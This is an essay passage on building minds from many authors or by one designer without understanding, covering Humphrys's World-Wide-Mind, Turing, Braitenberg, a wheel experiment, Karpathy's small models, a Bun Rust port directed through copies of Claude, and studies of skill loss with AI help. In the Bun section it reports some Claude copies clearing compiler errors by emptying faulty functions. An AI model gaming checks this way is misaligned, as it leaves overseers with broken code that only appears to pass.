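This layered competition comes from Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI. In *Building a hybrid Society of Mind using components from ten different authors*, O'Leary and Humphrys summarise his book *The Society of Mind* as describing a mind made of agencies, each with its own agents under a master agent. When one agency wins control of the body, the agents inside that agency compete with each other. Many researchers agreed with this picture, and some had built modular minds, but each was the work of a single author or group. O'Leary and Humphrys thought AI had suffered from "not enough authors", just as others blamed a lack of speed or data.

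### Choosing an action by numbers

If each mind sends only the name of an action, the action-selection server can do little more than pick the most popular suggestion, or a random one if no two agree. Humphrys wanted the minds to send more information, but thought it premature to define a language in which minds by different authors could reason with one another, so he had them send numbers.

A mind's Q-value for an action measures how good that action is for the mind's own goal. Its W-value measures how much it would lose if another mind got its way:

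W = Q(own action) − Q(winning action)

Suppose the creature sees food and a predator. A feeding mind gives eating a Q-value of 5 and running 4. A fleeing mind gives running 10 and eating 2. If the creature runs, the feeding mind loses 5 − 4 = 1. If it eats, the fleeing mind loses 10 − 2 = 8. One of Humphrys's rules, "Minimize the Worst Unhappiness", picks the action whose largest loss to any mind is smallest, so the creature runs. The server applies this rule by comparing 1 with 8, without needing to know what food or a predator is.

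Another of his rules adds up the losses, which goes wrong when parts overlap. With ten copies of the feeding mind, running causes a total loss of 10 and eating still causes a loss of 8, so the creature stays to eat. The copies make no difference under the worst-loss rule, because each loses only 1 from running. Humphrys needed a rule that duplicates wouldn't affect, since he expected them everywhere.

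Neither rule ensures that different authors' numbers use the same units. Suppose the feeding mind had been written with numbers ten times as large, 50 for eating and 40 for running. On its own, it would behave as before. But it would now lose 10 if the creature ran, more than the fleeing mind's 8, so the creature would eat in front of the predator. Adding 100 to both numbers instead would change nothing, because the subtraction that produces W-values cancels it.

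Humphrys used a finding from his doctoral research, that scaling a mind's values changes its W-values but not its preferences. A user could ask for a "strong" version of a mind, with larger numbers, or a "weak" one, with smaller numbers, and adjust the strengths until the whole creature behaved well. That may work, but the user then has to decide how much fleeing matters compared with feeding, and she has to know what good behaviour looks like. Real economies limit bids in another way, because a bidder who pays too much for one thing has less to spend on the next. Humphrys noted that his protocol could carry such payments between minds, as in Eric Baum's "economy of mind", but his basic rules don't give minds budgets.

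### What people built with it

By 2002 Humphrys and O'Leary had put two small grid worlds online, with food and moving predators. A mind written in one programming language could explore a world written in another. The next year they worked with minds that ten students had written for stacking labelled blocks in order. The three most reliable passed 97% of their tests. A hand-written program that used the best mind, and switched to the next best whenever one failed, passed every test.

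O'Leary and Humphrys also had a program assemble a mind automatically. It recorded which minds had succeeded from each kind of starting position and chose among them at random, in proportion to their successes. Combining the minds made the result more reliable, and this version also passed every test, but with fifteen blocks in five columns it needed 200 moves on average, compared with 49 for the best single mind.

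O'Leary, Humphrys and Walshe then ran a much larger trial, described in *Constructing an animat mind using 505 sub-minds from 234 different authors*. They used a version of a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell had written for his doctorate. A mind in this world controls an animal that has to eat, drink, avoid predators and sleep in its den, and the mind's score is the number of times the animal mates. Most of the 234 authors were undergraduates doing an assignment. The researchers encouraged them to "cheat" by using one another's minds as parts, but fewer than 5% of the 505 minds were built this way.

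O'Leary then built ten combinations himself. The best one usually took its actions from a mind that kept the animal alive for a long time, but switched to a more single-minded one whenever that one chose courting or mating. It averaged 3.7 matings, against 3.65 for the best single mind, and O'Leary and colleagues conclude that people can make superior minds by combining existing ones. The lead is very small for the best of ten attempts, and eight of the ten did worse than the best single mind. The minds also averaged only about nine runs each, whereas Tyrrell had tested each of his designs 1,650 times.

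Tyrrell's best design averaged 8.09 matings, and a later one by Joanna Bryson averaged 9.12, each the work of a single designer. The comparison is loose, because O'Leary's rewritten version of the world was not identical to the original, and because the trial relied on students with six weeks rather than a research community. But the trial gives no sign that many authors can outdo one good one. It also didn't test the W-values, because each author would have had to understand and correctly program the method behind them, and because Tyrrell's world had too many states for the learning methods Humphrys had in mind.

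The project continued for years. Walshe, Humphrys and Ó Leary, in *Constructing Complex Brains*, turned to sub-minds written by biotechnology authors, and *A High-Speed Architecture for Building Hybrid Minds* describes work on a faster protocol and on assembling minds automatically. *Massively Multi-Author Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (Pendlebury, Humphrys and Walshe, 2012), an article in the magazine of the European research consortium ERCIM, describes a version in which authors uploaded the minds they had written to one central server. Its worlds included a tennis game and a battle simulation. Some of its minds combined several others, "or even dozens", and Pendlebury and colleagues hoped for hundreds of thousands. They report no scores showing that the combined minds outperformed their parts.

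On 12 February 2018 Humphrys launched Ancient Brain, a site where people write and share such programs. His overview page, *World-Wide-Mind publications*, says the World-Wide-Mind dream came true with this launch, but gives no figures for combined minds.

### Whether selection can replace understanding

Humphrys hoped that millions of internet users would try out minds in their spare time, keep what worked and pass it on. He didn't expect researchers to find the good combinations by themselves. He compared the users to the farmers and breeders who produced racehorses and fruit trees over thousands of years without modern science.

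Breeders show that people can improve something without understanding its mechanism. But two dogs nearly always produce a working dog, whereas Humphrys himself guessed that 99% of the combinations a user could choose would produce a mind unable to make sense of the world. Trying combinations would also be slow, because the 505 student minds form 127,260 possible pairs and a single run of a combined mind could take more than an hour and a half. Testing just one pair as often as Tyrrell tested his designs would take over a hundred days of continuous running.

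O'Leary chose his pairs by reading the scoreboard, which recorded every mind's meals, injuries and actions, and working out what each mind was good at. The mind with the best single run slept a great deal and ate too little, for example, so he paired it with one that ate often. He knew nothing about the code inside, but he understood what each part tended to do and why the animal might need it. With selection, he didn't have to study the parts in detail, but he still had to think about how they would work as a whole.

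### Who repairs it

Humphrys proposed to handle failures through duplication. If one mind goes offline, the action-selection server stops waiting for it and chooses among the rest, and a user can keep her own copy of any part she can't do without. The blocks program showed on a small scale that this works when a part stops responding or fails in some other obvious way.

It helps less when every part is running and the animal still behaves badly. O'Leary had high hopes for one of his ten combinations, which calculated how badly the animal needed food, a mate and so on, and gave control to a specialist in whatever it needed most. It achieved only 2.46 matings. O'Leary and colleagues suspect that it kept interrupting minds partway through plans, and that the next mind could not continue them. One mind might be walking the animal towards a mate when another took over and turned it around. Every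 part could have been working properly, which would leave no faulty one to replace.

They suggest that minds could indicate when an action is only a step towards a goal. That is a sensible fix, but it requires authors to design their minds to work with one another's, and Humphrys had built the scheme so that they wouldn't have to. A user can always add another wrapper to override the bad behaviour, but this risks repeating what happened to Naur's compiler, whose later programmers also kept adding to a structure they didn't understand.

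The economy analogy has a related weakness. Humphrys expected thousands of authors to leave their minds running long after they had moved on. Somebody once understood each part, but that person may no longer be available when a user's creature breaks and the user needs their help.

### Agents that call one another today

Companies have since published protocols that let AI agents from different makers work together. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol of 2025, each agent publishes a description of its skills, and another maker's agent can send it a task and receive the result without access to its internal workings. Humphrys also wanted programs to stay on their owners' machines, with their internal workings hidden.

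However, these agents hand tasks to one another and remain separate systems, rather than competing for one body. Humphrys drew nearly the same contrast with the agent research of his day, which gave each body one mind, while he wanted to put many minds into one body. Today's agents can also send each other instructions in ordinary English, which avoids much of the difficulty that made him settle for numbers. And because each agent comes with a published description of its purpose, a person who combines several has at least an outline to work from when something goes wrong.

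## The argument that a designer need not understand what is built

O'Leary chose which minds to combine by reading a scoreboard, and he knew nothing about the code inside them. People who think that one designer could build a whole mind generalise from cases like this. Their argument goes as follows:

1. A search or a learning process can produce a working mechanism that nobody designed in detail.
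2. Running the process takes only an understanding of the method.
3. The person who runs it can tell from the system's behaviour whether it has succeeded.
4. Therefore a person can build a system without understanding its mechanism, and so can a group.

The conclusion removes one reason for wanting many builders, the idea that someone has to understand a mind before anyone can build it, but it doesn't favour one builder over many.

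### Turing's engineers and teachers

In 1950, Turing twice allowed for designers who do not understand what they build. He first wanted to let machines built with any engineering technique take part in the imitation game, including a machine that works but whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental". He then narrowed the rule to digital computers, since allowing every technique might have let in a person grown from a single skin cell. Writing a digital computer's program does not guarantee that anybody understands what it does, as Turing explained when he discussed machines that learn.

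Turing proposed to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He did not expect the first version to be any good, so the experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the program and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. The teaching was also a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. In the simplest version, a reward makes the machine more likely to repeat what it just did, and a punishment makes it less likely. The machine adjusts itself, so the teacher can reward a good answer without knowing what inside the machine produced it.

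Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

He illustrated search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A solver can try each number from 51 until she reaches 81, which works because 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. She has to know how to check a number, but she needs no theory about which numbers have this property. All three premises hold for the puzzle.

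In 1950, it was a conjecture that these premises hold for a mind. Turing had taught one child machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. Evolution was better evidence for the first premise, since it produced human minds without anybody understanding them, though it took an enormous amount of time. Turing hoped that an experimenter would be faster, because if she could trace the cause of a weakness, she could probably think of a change that would help. On his account, a builder can do without understanding the mechanism, but her search will take longer.

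The search can be very long if the teacher's verdicts are the only guide. Turing pointed out that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives at most one binary digit of information from each. If all of the billion binary digits he allowed for the imitation game had to reach the machine this way, a teacher who gave one verdict a second, eight hours a day, would need about 95 years. Turing's remedy was to give the machine instructions in a language as well. Neural network training avoids the problem differently, because a computer compares each output with a stored answer and nobody has to judge it.

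### Braitenberg's vehicles

The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had already built a machine that searched for stability. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* describes his Homeostat of 1948, which changed its own internal states until it and its surroundings became stable together. Its many possible states made it good at finding a stable one but hard to analyse. William Grey Walter, another cyberneticist, remarked that the experimenter could not tell exactly what circuit the machine had at a given moment without "killing" it and dissecting it. Ashby understood how his machine searched, but he would have had to take it apart to learn what it had found.

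In his book *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of the book, the law is that designing a mechanism from scratch is generally easier than working out how an existing one operates. Braitenberg illustrated it with a series of imaginary carts, starting with very simple ones.

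One of these carts has left and right light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, each driving the wheel on its side. A wire runs from each sensor to the motor on the same side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead of the cart and to its left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the cart swings right, away from the lamp. As the light fades, both motors slow down, so the cart spends most of its time in dark places.

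If we cross the wires so that the left sensor drives the right wheel, and leave the lamp where it was, the right wheel spins faster and the cart turns left, towards the lamp. The light gets stronger as the cart approaches, which speeds up both motors, and the cart hits the lamp at full speed.

Braitenberg expected people who watched these carts to describe them as characters. The University of Sussex's notes on the book quote passages in which the cart with straight wires is a "coward" and the one with crossed wires is "aggressive". An observer might then suppose that the aggressive cart recognises lamps and decides to attack them, but it has only two sensors, two wires and two motors. Braitenberg thought that people who analyse a mechanism from outside tend to overestimate its complexity. He also thought that they could never identify it with certainty, because there are always "many different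 mechanisms with identical behavior" (quoted in Swarthmore's *Lab 4*, 2007, a student exercise on the vehicles).

These carts support the argument less than they seem to, because although the observer doesn't understand them, the builder put in every wire and understands them perfectly. They fit equally well with the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico's view that people can understand only what they have made. LibreTexts presents Vico as a forerunner of this way of working.

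But someone who makes every part of a machine may still be unable to predict how the whole will behave. Grey Walter built small robots called "tortoises" from two radio valves, a light sensor, a touch sensor and two motors. A tortoise wandered in dim light, drove straight ahead in moderate light and veered away from bright light. He called its behaviour "remarkably unpredictable". In front of a mirror, a tortoise flickered and jigged about. Nobody had designed this dance, but Grey Walter could explain it afterwards from the parts, even if he had not predicted it. The tortoise carried a lamp, so the mirror was both an obstacle and a source of attractive light.

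The builders of Braitenberg's sixth kind of vehicle keep many carts driving around on a table and hurriedly copy ones that have not yet fallen off. They make mistakes in copying. Most mistakes send the new cart over the edge, but occasionally one helps a cart stay on, and they copy that cart too. Eventually the table holds good carts that nobody designed. The builders know how the carts came about, but to learn how one works they have to analyse it like any other observer. Vico's principle fails for them because they made a selection process, and that process produced the carts.

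### A wheel that improved from hand to hand

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in 2019 whether people can improve a real device in this way. They asked French students to speed up a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions. Its speed depended on how close the weights were to the axle, because closer weights make a wheel easier to spin, and on how high its centre of mass was at the start, because a higher one helps it accelerate.

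Each student had five tries. The students worked in 14 chains of five, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The wheels improved a good deal. On the last try, the wheels of the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and those of the fifth students averaged 145.7, close to the maximum of about 154. The students' scores on the ten questions did not improve, averaging 4.60 for the first students and 4.47 for the fifth.

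In another 14 chains, the students also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast. This had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved, and little on the scores. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that covered both factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and did worse on questions about the other factor than students who had inherited no theory. Passing on a partial explanation can therefore hold a community back.

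In its 2019 announcement of the results, *It is not necessary to understand a technology*, the French research agency CNRS described the students' settings as "more or less random". This is an overstatement, because many of the wheels had their centre of mass in the area that gives a fast start. The students therefore had useful hunches, whatever their test scores.

François Osiurak's team in Lyon suspected that the test was at fault. They rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* reports that understanding increased as the wheels got faster.

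A third version of the experiment, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024), helps to explain the disagreement. The researchers tested ninety people in Gothenburg, most of them students. Scores on the original ten questions rose only slightly along the chains and were unrelated to wheel speed. But the participants also wrote theories, which the researchers marked from 0 to 4. These marks rose over the first four places in the chains, and higher marks were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

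This is a good criticism, and it makes it much less certain that understanding failed to improve than that the wheels got faster. But it doesn't show that understanding made them faster. People late in a chain inherited both better settings and other people's theories, so speed and theories could have improved together without one causing the other. The argument about designers needs only the modest result that people can get a device to work well without fully understanding why it works, and it is enough for this that only six of the 56 theories were complete.

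The wider dispute is about how much individual reasoning contributes to technology. Osiurak and his colleague Emanuelle Reynaud consider it the main contributor. Derex and Boyd, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, reply that the two neglect how much time and energy people would need to acquire skills if they lacked the ability to learn from others. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, still accepts that a technology can improve without accurate causal understanding if people selectively copy what succeeds.

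None of this shows how far such a process can go. Four weights with twelve positions each allow 20,736 settings, and a chain of five students came close to the best one with 25 tries and some sensible hunches. There are far more possible designs for a mind, and few people have useful hunches about most of them.

### Programs that outgrow their programmers

Programmers can also stop understanding a system they wrote by hand. Weizenbaum (1975) described how this happens to compulsive programmers, or "hackers". A hacker starts a grand project without a plan and keeps adding subsystems to it. When something fails, he patches it to remove the visible trouble. Since he has no general theory of the whole, he can discover how the subsystems affect one another only "piecemeal and by experiment". As the program grows, it becomes less stable, and he divides his time between adding features and finding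 out why the old ones malfunction.

Weizenbaum compared such programs to cities and national economic policies, which people can also hack together without understanding. He meant the comparison as a warning, though Humphrys later used cities and economies as encouragement. Weizenbaum added that not everyone who called themselves a hacker was a compulsive programmer, and that few of the sophisticated time-sharing systems and language translators of the time would have existed without hackers' creative work.

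Minsky had described much the same process more cheerfully in the 1967 essay *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily Formulated Ideas*. He expected several programmers at distant terminals to try one large program on different examples and keep adding advice to it. The program would become more effective, though none of them would understand all of it. He conceded that it might also get worse, and that nobody might then be able to fix it. Because such a program has no single programmer, Minsky argued that people should stop repeating that a computer does only what its programmer told it to do.

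The two men agreed on most of the facts but differed over what a programmer gains by working this way. Minsky saw building as a way to investigate the mind. According to LibreTexts, he complained in 1995 that only about one person in twenty "gets" the idea of inventing mechanisms for psychological problems and seeing what those mechanisms can and cannot do. Weizenbaum thought the hacker learns nothing of the kind, because he has technique but no knowledge and so has "nothing to form theories about".

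Weizenbaum accepted that people often write programs in order to understand, so his complaint was only about programmers who never reach that understanding. It doesn't apply to Grey Walter, who built his tortoises to find out what simple parts could do together and came away with explanations. It may apply to somebody who patches a program until it stops crashing without learning why the patches work.

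### When other people rely on the system

A builder who doesn't understand her own system can still monitor it, but people who depend on it may be unable to do even that. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised at MIT, is about this problem.

Ronni Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it, for what, and by what standard. An airline's reservation system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but obscure to the analysts who have to modify it. She also counted the people who choose, design and maintain a computer system as part of it. Even if a programmer understands every line of the code, the system can be incomprehensible in relation to the problem that its users believe it solves. This can happen when the designers have quietly replaced the original problem with one that was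 easier to program.

Rosenberg's main thesis is that people have to trust systems they cannot understand. If people cannot explain or trace what a large system does, she argued, they can either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically. People buy computers to avoid doing the work by hand, so they accept the output, and their reliance turns into unjustified trust. She also asked who is responsible for a system that evolved into its present form and cannot be said to have an author, quoting Weizenbaum's 1972 claim that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says".

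Rosenberg's choice between doing the work and trusting blindly is too stark, because some answers are much easier to check than to find, as with the number 81. An airline can compare its passenger lists with the people who turn up at the gate. But Rosenberg is right about answers that nobody can check easily, or can check only after acting on them. For those, users depend epistemically on whoever built and tested the system. If the builder did not understand the mechanism either, users can depend only on the builder's tests.

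Rosenberg doubted that better engineering would solve this. Stricter coding rules and mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification can make the program clearer, but they don't show whether the specification itself is right.

### How much good behaviour shows

The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise. The premise is clearly true of the number puzzle, where one check shows whether an answer is correct. It also holds for the imitation game as Turing defined it, since a machine succeeds by convincing interrogators, however it works inside. Most systems, however, have to work on inputs that nobody has tried.

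A long record of a program's answers may not let a tester predict the next one, even when the program is tiny. Turing wrote a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its response to a new number. Trying all of the roughly ten million billion possible numbers, at two seconds each, would take more than 500 million years. Turing used the example to argue that people could follow laws of behaviour that observers never discover.

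Statistics can help a tester who wants to know only how often a system fails. Suppose a network gets 1,000 test cases right, all drawn at random from the cases it will handle in use. If it failed on three cases in a thousand, its chance of passing every test would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, so the tester can be fairly confident that it fails less often than that. This may be good enough for sorting photographs of dogs, but a system that makes a million decisions a day could pass the same test and still make nearly 3,000 mistakes a day.

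The calculation also assumes that the cases in use resemble the cases in the test. If every photograph of a husky in both the training set and the test set shows snow, a network that has learned to detect snow will score as well as one that has learned to recognise huskies. This is Braitenberg's point that different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour. The difference would appear only in a photograph without snow, such as one of a husky on a beach, so adding more snowy photographs to the test would not reveal it.

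*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* raises the same difficulty about techniques that people copy. Generations of people have prepared manioc, a root that can be poisonous, without knowing the reasons for the steps. Their method works as long as the situation stays the same. If the usual materials run out, or an old tool has to serve a new purpose, people often need to know why a method worked before they can adapt it.

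A defender of the argument can answer that the builder should test her system in more varied conditions and train it again when it fails. This is roughly what Turing's teacher does, and it is reasonable where failures do little harm and are easy to notice. It is a poor policy where a single failure would do great harm, or where nobody would recognise a failure for years. Knowing something about the mechanism helps in both cases, because it helps the builder decide what to test. A builder who knows that her network responds to snow, for example, will think to test it on beach scenes before customers use it.

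Explanations can also be wrong, as the students' theories about the wheel showed, so understanding cannot replace testing. Premise 3 still holds if it is narrowed to the claim that behaviour can show that a system does a stated task well enough under conditions like those of the test.

### What this leaves for understanding

With premise 3 narrowed in this way, the argument succeeds. A builder can produce a mechanism without understanding it, as people do when they train a neural network from 100 lines of code. The community view therefore cannot rest on the claim that someone must understand a mind before building it.

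One person might still be unable to build a mind for reasons other than a lack of understanding. The argument assumes that the search finds something, and doesn't establish how much data, machinery and time that would take. Small language models trained by one person are better evidence of those requirements than anything Turing or Braitenberg could offer.

The argument also doesn't show whether anyone can understand the system later. Ashby could have stopped his Homeostat and traced its circuit, and researchers can read every parameter of a trained network. A builder's initial ignorance is not evidence that she or anyone else must remain ignorant. She has a practical reason to try to understand the system, since Turing's experimenter improves her machine faster once she can trace the cause of a weakness.

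## How much one person can build, and what it depends on

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and former head of AI at Tesla, published the code for nanochat, a small chatbot. Goldman (2025) reported in *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* that anyone with one suitable server and about $100 could train a copy. Nanochat appears to be a language model built by a single designer, though "single designer" can mean several things.

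Saying that one person built a system can mean that they wrote all of it, as Winograd wrote SHRDLU, or that they directed other people's work, as Lenat did with Cyc. It can also mean that they relied on nothing from anyone else, but even Winograd used LISP and Halliday's ideas about grammar. One person would need other people's tools and ideas to build a mind, but the same is true of simple things like a bookcase. It is more useful to ask how much one person can write or direct, and how much of the result comes from what other people supplied.

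### Karpathy's one-person language models

Nanochat has around 8,000 lines of code (Willison, 2025, *nanochat*), mostly Python that uses PyTorch, a library for neural networks. According to the project's own description, *nanochat*, the code covers every stage. It cuts text into short pieces, trains a network on them, trains it further, tests it, and puts it behind a web page where people can talk to it.

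Karpathy suggests renting a machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips for about $24 an hour. After four hours of training, which cost roughly $100, the model can hold a conversation, and Willison describes a sample as "almost coherent". After twelve hours, which cost roughly $290, it slightly outperforms GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

In February 2026 Karpathy published *microgpt*, a much smaller program that fits a language model and its training into 200 lines of Python without any outside library (Karpathy, 2026). He says the file contains the whole algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". The program trains on 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones. MarketNews, which reposted his announcement, says this takes about a minute on a laptop.

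The program works with 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a marker for where a name begins or ends. At each training step it takes one name, and the network gives a probability to every possible next symbol. The program then calculates the loss, which is higher when the network gave the actual next symbol a lower probability. A network that gives all 27 symbols equal probability has a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026). A network would have the same loss if it narrowed the next symbol down to about eleven equally likely candidates.

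Anyone who knows the design can account for all 4,192 parameters by kind. Each of the 27 symbols has 16 parameters for input and 16 for output, which makes 864. Each of the 16 possible positions in a name also has 16, which adds 256. Another 1,024 let the network use information from earlier letters, and the remaining 2,048 belong to a layer that processes the result.

Karpathy therefore understands the method about as well as anyone could, but that doesn't tell him how the trained network works. If microgpt gives "kamon" a higher probability than "kamun", he might work out why in a few days, because it has so few parameters. The same question would be far harder to answer for the larger nanochat model he put online, which has 32 layers to microgpt's one.

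### What he took from other people

Microgpt uses no libraries, but it still relies on other people's ideas. Its network is a simplified version of GPT-2, which uses the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Its rule for adjusting the parameters, Adam, comes from a 2014 paper by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. The file is short partly because Karpathy spent a long time shortening it. He calls it the culmination of several earlier projects and "a decade-long obsession" with reducing language models to their essentials.

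Nanochat depends on much more. Its acknowledgements, reposted in *Build a ChatGPT Clone for $100*, thank two companies, Hugging Face for two collections of training text and Lambda for computing power. They also list Alec Radford, lead author of the GPT-2 paper, as "Chief LLM Advisor".

Some of this help only saved Karpathy time. He wrote his own replacement for the parts of PyTorch he needed in microgpt, but he could not have written the training text. All of nanochat's information about the world comes from text that a huge number of people wrote for other reasons. Cyc's staff spent 2,000 person-years trying to write down common sense, whereas Karpathy downloaded text that already contained a good deal of it. So one person can now build a system with far more content than she could write in a lifetime, if many other people have already written that content.

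Karpathy's remark about efficiency is true of the algorithm, but it understates what everything else contributes. MarketNews lists what ChatGPT has that microgpt lacks, including billions of parameters, trillions of pieces of training text, further training after the first round, and the infrastructure to serve many users. A network trained only on first names will produce only first names, however correct its algorithm is.

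### One engineer directing 64 copies of Claude

Jarred Sumner has been a single designer in two of these senses. He spent a year writing the first version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, by himself. He wrote it in the language Zig and began by translating part of an existing tool line by line. A team later joined him, and by 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In May of that year he directed its translation into another language, Rust, which took eleven days.

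In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that he wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that kept crashing Bun. He estimates that the rewrite would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. He used Claude Fable 5 for it, a model Anthropic had not yet released, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he was describing his employer's product, and no outsider has checked most of his figures.

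Sumner started by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and turned the conversation into a guide. Claude then listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he set copies of Claude to work on all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner ran about 50 such workflows over the eleven days, with up to 64 copies working at once. At the peak, they produced about 1,300 new lines a minute.

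None of the code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and some copies of Claude got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner added a rule telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, rather than repairing the functions by hand, and the problem stopped within hours. He then had the copies work through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, and merged the new version once it passed all the tests on every platform.

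The Zig code already specified what the new program should do, so Sumner did not have to decide that. Because the tests were written in a third language, they worked equally well on both versions. People had spent five years writing that code and those tests. The port is therefore strong evidence that one person can direct a translation of this size, but much weaker evidence that one person could direct the design of something new. Nobody trying to build a mind has a working original to copy or a million existing checks for it to pass.

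Sumner claims that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code already runs on the Rust version of Bun. Willison (2026) searched his own installation of Claude Code and found the version number 1.4.0, when the newest public release of Bun was 1.3.14. This supports the claim that the new version is in use, but it isn't evidence about the cost or the eleven days.

Sumner also depended on one company's model, Fable. Gergely Orosz writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when they met in San Francisco, Fable was unavailable because of United States export controls. A person who directs human staff can lose them too, but is unlikely to lose all of them at once because of a government order.

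### Who understands the new Bun

Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the Rust code, because the translation is so literal. He checked that the reviewing copies were catching real differences, and he read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the two versions side by side. He cannot have read all of it in the eleven days, because the port added just over a million lines, and he would have had to read about 95 lines a minute for sixteen hours a day.

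His claim is still fairly plausible for the overall design, because the translation kept the old architecture and the people who knew the reasons for it were still there. In Naur's terms, they kept their theory of the program while its text changed. Sumner had built up much of that theory by writing the first version himself. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, recalls that Sumner jumped into problems he was not yet equipped to solve and learned a great deal this way.

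The claim fails for some of the details. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, and says that most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers often write checks that some condition holds. In Bun's Zig version, the code inside such a check always runs. The Rust version used a kind of check that is left out of the released program, along with any code inside it. One of these checks contained the code that added a file to a list Bun needed for updating web pages during development, so the released program never added the file. A reader who relied on her knowledge of Zig would have expected it to.

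Another fault came from a placeholder left in the translation. The Zig code calculated how much space to set aside for long file names, but the translation used the number 64, with a comment saying that the real value would come later. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Sumner reports fixes for all 19 faults, so the team can at least repair the new program when something visibly breaks. But their understanding of it depends on having known the old one. Sumner plans to rewrite the code gradually in a more natural Rust style, and programmers who never worked on the Zig version will join. The team will then be less able to rely on his argument that the two versions are alike, and will have to learn the Rust code itself.

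### Whether people learn what they delegate

Sumner knew Bun before he handed the work to Claude. Someone who delegates from the beginning might never gain that knowledge. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this with 52 software developers. They all used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

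The developers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about three-quarters of the typical spread in scores (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in a hundred experiments (p = 0.010). Anthropic, whose fellowship programme ran the study, gives the averages as 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a slightly larger gap than 4.15 points out of 27. The developers with the assistant also finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.391).

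The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

How developers used the assistant seems to have mattered too. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the better scorers may simply have been more curious to begin with.

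In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions the popular reading of the study as proof that AI makes people slower and dumber. The study has clear limits. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it is weak evidence of what people remember a month later. It also tested knowledge of a new library, Trio, and someone might learn little about Trio while still understanding her own program.

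*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind of knowledge. In the study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some worked with an agent that edited their code directly, and the others with a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then did much worse on questions about their own code, with an effect size above 0.80.

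All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete game. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the students who had used the agent did worse. Novices with the agent also produced first versions as accurate as those of more skilled students, but understood them less well. This fits Oertel and colleagues' result with planted errors, although their gap was smaller.

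Using AI can sometimes help people learn. Lira (2025), in *Learning not cheating*, found that people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort but later wrote better letters without it. Lira attributes this to the AI showing them good examples tailored to their own work. Some of the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study may have benefited in the same way when they asked for explanations.

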